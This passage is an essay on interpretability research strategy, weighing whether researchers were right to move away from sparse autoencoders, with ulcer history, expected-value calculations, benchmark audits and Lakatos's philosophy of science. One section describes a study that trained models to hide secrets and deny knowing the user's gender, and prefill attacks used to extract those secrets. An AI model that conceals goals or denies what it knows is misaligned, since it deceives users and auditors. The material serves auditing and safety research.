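Many accounts blame a 1954 study by Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist. Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach lining, but used a technique that could not reveal this kind. According to these accounts, everyone acted sensibly on a careful and widely read study, and the field lost three decades. Zollman used the case this way.

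Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still working on the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only listed them among other factors, while 145 papers contained the string "acid". Research on the theory had almost stopped before Palmer's study, so the study could hardly have ended it. The search covered only one database and one language, so it may have missed some work, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change this conclusion.

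The bacterial theory seems to have declined for several reasons. Its early supporters blamed the wrong microbes, and other scientists could not reproduce their results. One supporter, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in and around the mouth and recommended surgery to remove its source. Meanwhile, surgeons found that cutting a nerve that controls stomach acid seemed to work, and doctors became interested in stress as a cause. Radomski and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that the theory still had promising lines of research in the 1950s. If that is right, scientists did abandon it too early, but not because a single result spread too fast.

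They add that other historical cases that fit Zollman's model are hard to find. When a few misleading results count against a good theory, some scientists usually keep defending it, and a controversy follows. That is roughly what happened with SAEs, which still have defenders at the companies that reduced work on them.

The revised history of ulcer research is more useful for judging alignment methods than the old one. When particular versions of the idea that some bacterium causes ulcers failed, scientists gave up the general idea. The move away from neurons in 2023 was similar.

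### How a test becomes a verdict

Researchers overcorrect partly because of how they test methods. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had "a hammer" and were "looking for a nail", and that it was unexpectedly hard to decide how much a result on one task should change their minds. A success may not carry over to tasks that weren't chosen to suit the method, and a failure may come from a task that suited it badly.

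An average over many tasks can hide the few on which a method beats the baseline. Suppose a method improves the score by 0.10 on 5 tasks out of 100 and lowers it by 0.02 on the other 95. Its average effect is −0.014, so a ranking by averages puts it below the baseline. A user can still gain 0.10 on each of the 5 tasks, but only if they can tell beforehand which ones they are.

Steering with SAE features is a documented case of a poor average hiding features that work. AxBench found poor average results over 500 concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen later found features that steered well and could identify them by their labels. For detection, the "quiver of arrows" test by Kantamneni and colleagues had largely ruled out this problem.

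Researchers can also reject a method for every use because it failed one kind of test. Peng and colleagues saw this risk for SAEs, whose negative results came from tests on known concepts. They wrote that these results "need not dissuade researchers" from using SAEs for discovery, which suggests they thought some researchers had been dissuaded, though they didn't show how many. Google DeepMind's team avoided this mistake in its published reasoning by naming discovery and debugging as uses for which SAEs might still help.

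Large early promises are the best-documented reason researchers drop more than the evidence supports. In the comments on his team's post, Nanda called the discovery of unknown concepts still promising, but "a weaker claim alone" than the early hopes for SAEs. A discovery tool might have counted as a success if its makers had promised only that, but it looked like a failure beside the hope of a complete dictionary. Debate may have suffered in the same way, since a gain of two percentage points in training seems small beside the hope of supervising systems far more capable than people. This is conjecture, however, because work on debate has grown.

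### The case for moving on

Denrell and March point out that guarding against abandoning a good method makes persisting with a poor one more likely. If researchers react more slowly to bad results, they keep more good methods through a run of bad luck, but they also spend longer on methods that will never work. Wu and O'Connor (2022) make the same point about whole fields in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* Arrangements that keep scientists working on different options can do harm by delaying agreement on an option that works.

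Time changes the calculation. Suppose a team's current method succeeds on 50 percent of its tasks. The team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a discredited rival would succeed on 60 percent, and an 80 percent chance that it would succeed on 40 percent. Suppose also that 30 trials would settle the question. If the rival is better, the team gains 0.1 successes on each of its *N* remaining tasks. If it is worse, the team loses 3 successes during the trials. The expected gain from trying it is:

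0.2 × 0.1 × *N* − 0.8 × 3 = 0.02*N* − 2.4

Running the trials has a positive expected gain only if the team has more than 120 tasks left. With 1,000 tasks left, the team should run them, since it can expect about 18 extra successes. With 60 left, it should not. Neither decision is careless or biased. A team that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has fewer tasks left than one that expects them in thirty, so it can reasonably drop a method that the other team should keep testing.

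This is close to the reasoning at Google DeepMind. The summary of Nanda's 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a team that now prioritizes work on the critical paths to safe artificial general intelligence. His example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where he thought simple steering had done better than more complex methods. In its own account, the team warned that curiosity-driven research can get stuck in "rabbit holes".

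Researchers also have limited attention. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. Although interpretability is one of his favourite fields, he would first invest heavily in people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He could not then name a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. Some interpretability tools have since become part of pre-release audits, but his priorities would still be reasonable for a company that has to decide about a model next month.

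Another argument, which Smith and colleagues made about SAEs, is that a very good method should not need a long search for a use. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a researcher starts with three possibilities and then sees the method perform worse than its baseline on five separate tasks.

| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of five losses | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great: beats the baseline on half of tasks | 20% | 3% | 1% |
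| Modest: beats it on 5% of tasks | 40% | 77% | 43% |
| Useless: never beats it | 40% | 100% | 56% |

After five losses, a method is very unlikely to be great. Anyone who was working on it because it might be great should stop without waiting for a sixth. But the losses barely change the chance that the method is modestly useful. Most of the probability taken from "great" moves to "useless", but some moves to "modestly useful". The evidence therefore supports leaving for better work, but not concluding that the method is worthless.

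The calculation assumes that the five tasks gave a great method a fair chance. Marks denied this for SAEs, criticizing "bad judgement" in the choice of tasks. If even a great method would have won on only 10 percent of the tasks that researchers chose, five losses would lower the first belief from 20 to about 14 percent. The strength of the argument from a long search therefore depends on the quality of the search. For SAEs the search was fairly good, because several groups had looked for wins in detection, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge.

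People who argue against dismissing a field usually point out that whole fields have been wrongly dismissed before. Potts recalls that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and that reinforcement learning went from unfashionable to central within a short time around 2022. He sensibly prefers to judge each claim rather than dismiss an area. But his examples are all fields that recovered, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that were rightly abandoned, so we can't tell from his examples how often a neglected method turns out to matter.

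Each team can have good reason to drop a method even when the field would be better off if some teams kept working on it. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the explorer does the work of trying a doubtful option and everyone benefits from the answer, so each team has a reason to leave the exploring to others. The opportunity-cost argument can justify one team in leaving a method, and perhaps most teams, but not the last few if the method might still be useful. The first people to work on a neglected use can learn a lot with modest effort, whereas the hundredth person on a popular one adds little.

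### Telling a sound reallocation from an overcorrection

Because a dropped method produces few new results, the absence of recent successes is poor evidence that researchers were right to drop it. The uses they dropped would be better evidence. If people followed the evidence from the probing studies, work on SAEs as detectors should have fallen much further after March 2025 than work on discovery. If both fell equally, people were probably reacting to the reputation of SAEs. Counting papers and projects by use could test this, but nobody has published such a count.

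The size of the original tests also matters, because the hot stove effect depends on unlucky early results. Researchers need about 150 tasks to distinguish a success rate of 60 percent from one of 50 percent. With that many, they would wrongly approve a 50 percent method 5 percent of the time and correctly approve a 60 percent method 80 percent of the time. The comparison of probes on 113 datasets comes close to this size, so its result is probably not due to bad luck. AxBench's 500 concepts are also ample, though critics dispute its labels. By contrast, Anthropic's comparison of NLAs and SAEs for discovery used only one kind of hidden motive, and another might have given a different result.

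A planned retest is the most direct evidence of whether researchers dropped too much. It should use current tools, cover the use that researchers dropped and be run by people with no stake in the result. If the method beats a good baseline that uses similar resources, researchers cut back too much, at least for that use. If it fails again on a fair test, they were right to move on. The work on neurons since late 2025 is a retest of this kind, except that it isn't independent.

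Even a successful retest would not show whether a team was wrong to leave. That depends on whether its members achieved more elsewhere than they probably would have by staying. Some of the people who produced the negative results on SAEs later helped develop NLAs, which did better than an SAE at finding a hidden motive. Leaving seems to have been the right choice for them, even if SAEs are still useful for tasks such as analysing 200,000 restaurant reviews.

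## How can the remaining uses of a method be kept without protecting a failed one?

Researchers can keep a method's remaining uses by preserving what takes little work or money to keep, such as trained models, test data and clear records, and by asking for new evidence before anyone puts much more of either into the method. Several groups have done parts of this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and other researchers have used what they preserved, although so far mostly for more research.

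### Saying what a negative result covers

A negative result is most useful when its authors name the claims they tested and the ones they didn't. In the discussion of his team's post, Nanda said that the team had tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and completely, but not whether SAEs help find unknown concepts. Someone who wants to use SAEs for discovery can then see that the experiment has little bearing on their plans.

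A list of tested claims also needs to include, for each claim, the reason the experiment would have come out differently if that claim were true. Smith and colleagues gave such a reason for their prediction about unfamiliar data, which is why Marks could dispute it.

They also reported that SAEs had helped them find accidental patterns in a dataset. They pointed out that this doesn't require an SAE for the model that will learn from the data, so an SAE for Gemma 2 could check data meant for a much larger model. But they added that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar patterns more simply, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

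Authors can also publish what would reopen the question. For Smith and colleagues, it was significant progress on the core defects of SAEs, and they saw Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign. Nine months later, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that its new collection used Matryoshka training, which resolved certain flaws in the first one. Nobody can tell whether that was significant progress, because Smith's team had not set a threshold. A condition is easier to apply if it specifies a task and a score, for example that adding SAE probes to the standard methods raises the average score on Kantamneni's 113 datasets by at least 0.01.

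### Turning a failed application into a standing test

Farrell and other researchers tried using SAEs to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, with poor results. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned that experiment into one of eight tests that anyone can run on a new SAE. The test selects features that are active much more often on texts about hazardous biology than on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. An SAE scores well if the model then fails questions about hazardous biology but still answers questions on other subjects.

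Karvonen and colleagues kept several tasks on which simpler methods beat SAEs, then trained and compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than some other designs at reconstructing activations but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size. A developer who looked only at reconstruction might have rejected the design that Google DeepMind later adopted.

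The tests used to judge a method also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures and recommended dropping two. The first deletes the features for, say, one profession and checks whether this harms a classifier for that profession more than classifiers for others. In its broader versions, which delete 50 or more features, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. The second tests how well deleting a few features removes an unwanted pattern from a classifier, and grew out of the experiment on gender that Marks had defended. In an artificial setting where Chanin knew the true features, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones.

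The most reliable measure came from Kantamneni's 113 datasets, which had also produced the best-known negative result. When Chanin ran it repeatedly on one SAE, its scores varied by about 0.2 percent, compared with 23 percent for one version of the profession test. It was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. So developers may have spent more than a year choosing between SAEs partly on noise, and they could have missed a real improvement.

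SAEBench also has a limit that better measures would not remove, which is that it mainly ranks SAEs against one another. This helps someone choose an SAE but doesn't show whether any of them is now worth using in place of a linear probe. On one task, Karvonen and colleagues report that every SAE beat a probe restricted to a few raw activations, but an ordinary linear probe uses all the activations and is a much stronger baseline. A standing test meant to reopen a question has to include the baseline that beat the method, and its maintainers have to update that baseline as other techniques improve.

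### Does the method add anything to the other tools?

A method that never ranks first may be worth keeping if it succeeds where the best one fails, but a ranking doesn't show whether it does. Suppose one tool finds the hidden problem in 80 percent of the models auditors examine, and another finds it in 50 percent. If the second succeeds only where the first does, it adds nothing. If their failures are independent, auditors who use both will find the problem in 90 percent of models, because both tools fail on only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent.

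Kantamneni and colleagues ran this kind of test for detection, but the evidence for discovery is thinner. The closest thing to such a test is in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to keep three kinds of secret. Some hint at a word they never say, others obey an encoded instruction without revealing it, and others tailor their answers to the user's gender while denying that they know the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret with the help of various techniques.

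Clues from SAEs consistently helped the auditor, but prefill attacks helped more in all three settings. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. Prefilling is also simpler because it requires no access to the model's activations.

The comparison doesn't show whether an auditor who already had the prefilled answers would also gain from the SAE clues. They might help, because a developer could train a model to resist prefill attacks, while a clue from activations doesn't depend on what the model will write. But the SAE clues might also point to the same secrets that prefilling easily reveals. Cywiński and colleagues published their models and code, so other researchers can measure how well the two methods work together.

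### Keeping models and interfaces public

Anyone who wants to try an SAE needs a trained one, and training a full set is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *Gemma Scope* for publishing SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offered these SAEs after the company released the successor for Gemma 3.

Neuronpedia is a free website where people can look up a feature, see the texts that activate it and use it to steer a model. Lin writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that it began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on serving researchers, and the site came to host SAEs. It kept the neurons, and its *Introduction* now lists 8.6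 million of them, from ten models, which people can browse alongside SAEs and newer methods.

Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data in March 2025, the month Google DeepMind's team announced that it was deprioritising SAEs, so others can run a copy if the original closes. The site also hosts the dictionary that Wu and colleagues trained for AxBench. It is listed under the paper's full title, which includes "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", so visitors see that finding when they open the collection.

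Later work has relied heavily on these resources. Two months after the deprioritisation, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that charts some of the steps a model takes towards an answer. The software's charts for Gemma use transcoders from Gemma Scope, and Neuronpedia hosts its interface. In August 2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated part of the analysis using 15 reference charts made by the software's developers, and took a first step towards comparing charts made from neurons with charts made from transcoders.

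The hidden-word models have a similar history. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used a ready-made Gemma Scope SAE on a model whose secret word was "smile". One feature for that word was strongly active while the model gave hints without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues then deliberately built their secret-keeping models on open models that already had public SAEs. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried a different way of building a dictionary on 21 hidden-word models. In 17 of them, the secret word was among the four best labels for at least one group of activations that had appeared only after the secret training. Hidden-word models, which researchers first studied with SAEs, thus proved useful for testing a rival method.

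These cases are good evidence that researchers use what others preserve, but weaker evidence that the research depended on preservation. Somebody might have trained substitutes, and nobody knows which projects would have gone ahead without Gemma Scope. None of these studies found an unexpected danger in a widely used model; researchers had planted the secrets, for example.

### Retesting when models or tools change

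Results about a method can depend on the model and on the version of the method. When Khan and colleagues switched to Qwen3-8B and differently trained SAEs, a feature's position among its neighbours still predicted whether it could steer at all, but no longer predicted how much steering the responsive features needed. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on one test in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. A failure in one model might disappear in another just as easily.

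A retest should include the old version of the method as well as the new one. In AxBench, SAE features scored 0.191 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model and 0.140 at layer 31. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output and reached 0.546 and 0.470, compared with about 1.07 for prompting at both layers. They also ran their own setup without the filter, which scored 0.293 and 0.387. About three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 therefore came from other differences between the two experiments. Without the unfiltered run, readers would have credited all of it to the choice of features.

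Retests on new models need new SAEs, which public collections can supply after a large laboratory has stopped working on them. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed SAEs that Chanin had contributed for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

### When is the upkeep worth paying?

Keeping everything forever would use up time and money that better methods need. A simple rule is to keep a method if

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *G* > *C*

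Here *p* is the chance that the method becomes useful, *r* is the chance that someone would rediscover it in time if everyone dropped it now, *G* is what it would add to the best alternative if it became useful, and *C* is the cost of keeping it until then.

Suppose a method has a 10 percent chance of becoming useful, in which case it would save 10 researcher-years, and a 50 percent chance of being rediscovered in time if it is dropped. Keeping it then saves an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 researcher-years. If maintaining it takes 0.2 researcher-years, it should be kept. If the chance of rediscovery is 90 percent, the expected saving falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1 researcher-years, and the method should be dropped. With these numbers, the decision changes when the chance of rediscovery passes 80 percent.

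An idea is more likely to be rediscovered than the things people have built with it. Later researchers could easily pick up the idea of an SAE again from published papers and code, but they would find it much harder to replace a full set of trained SAEs. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, which most academic groups could not do. Neurons needed the least protection, since every copy of a model contains them, and researchers returned to them within about three years. How soon rediscovery happens also matters. Doctors rediscovered the bacterial cause of ulcers only after decades of treating patients for excess acid.

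Upkeep is easy to underestimate. In an early funding request on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week, or about 1.75 full-time jobs, and doing every job on Neuronpedia alone. The site now offers eight kinds of tool besides its programming interface, so if running it still took the same effort, each kind would take about 0.22 researcher-years per year. A method worth 0.5 researcher-years would justify a little over two years of that upkeep. This estimate is rough because the site has since gained other contributors and funders, but it suggests repeating the calculation every year or two.

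Researchers can also keep some parts of a method and drop others. In the first example, suppose that storing the trained models and test data would preserve four fifths of the value, 0.4 researcher-years, and take 0.02 researcher-years to maintain. An interactive website would take much more work and add at most the remaining 0.1, so it probably wouldn't be worthwhile unless several methods shared it. Paying a team to keep improving the method would need a far stronger case.

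The rule depends on guesses by people who are rarely neutral. Those who dropped a method after bad early results may underestimate its chances, as the hot stove effect predicts, while those who stayed have reasons to overestimate them. Multiplying small probabilities by enormous gains causes another problem. Lin argues that improving the odds of a good outcome from AI by even 0.01 percent would save many lives in expectation. That may be true, but the same argument would justify keeping any method, including two that compete for the same money. Measuring the gain in researcher-years makes it easier to compare methods.

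### Retreating to a narrower claim

Supporters of a failed method can always retreat to a narrower claim. The claim for SAEs has already shrunk from providing a complete dictionary of a model's features to helping researchers find concepts nobody had thought of. If that fails, someone can propose another use, and this can continue indefinitely whatever the experiments show.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos dealt with this problem around 1970. He observed that scientists who meet contrary evidence usually protect their central ideas by changing some side assumption. He did not think this was wrong in itself, but he judged the change by whether it predicted something new that turned out to be true. He called a research programme progressive if its changes did this, and degenerating if they only explained away failures.

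Two episodes in astronomy show the difference. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, which people called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein's general relativity eventually accounted for the orbit without it. Both proposals protected Newton's theory from contrary evidence, but only the first led to a discovery.

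Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover, provided they admitted its poor record. His fellow philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. That objection is hard to answer when people are deciding who gets money and staff, so a practical version of Lakatos's distinction needs a deadline:

1. Supporters name the narrow use, the task and the score that would count as success before they run the experiment.
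2. The method beats a strong baseline that uses similar resources, or clearly improves the results when people use both.
3. This happens by a date that the supporters chose at the start.

Google DeepMind's team has a looser rule for exploratory work. Its researchers may choose a task after they have found something interesting, and may extend a fixed period of exploration, though the team recommends extending it only once. This makes sense when people are still looking for a use, but a task chosen because the method did well on it can't also confirm the method. Confirmation has to come from new data, as it did in the study of headlines.

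An explanation of a model's behaviour can meet the second requirement too. Supporters can use it to predict what the model will do in a new situation and compare their predictions with those of someone who has only read the model's outputs.

SAEs have a mixed record on this test. The comparisons of text collections by Jiang and colleagues were a new success of the kind the narrower claim predicted, although the language models that SAEs beat are now out of date. But SAEs did worse than other methods on models with secrets and in the hidden-motive game. The remaining claim is even narrower, covering the analysis of large text collections. Its supporters could test it by predicting now that an SAE will find more confirmed differences in a new collection than the best current language model on the same budget.

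Debate offers a clearer example of a narrower claim. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic is useful when it knows more than the judge and the judge keeps checking. These two conditions might only describe the few pairs of models they tested, but anyone can test them on a new pair by measuring both before the debate, predicting whether the critic will help, and comparing the prediction with the result.

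A method that fails such a test should get no new staff or computing time. Its trained models can stay online, with the failed test recorded beside them, as long as the calculation above justifies their small upkeep.
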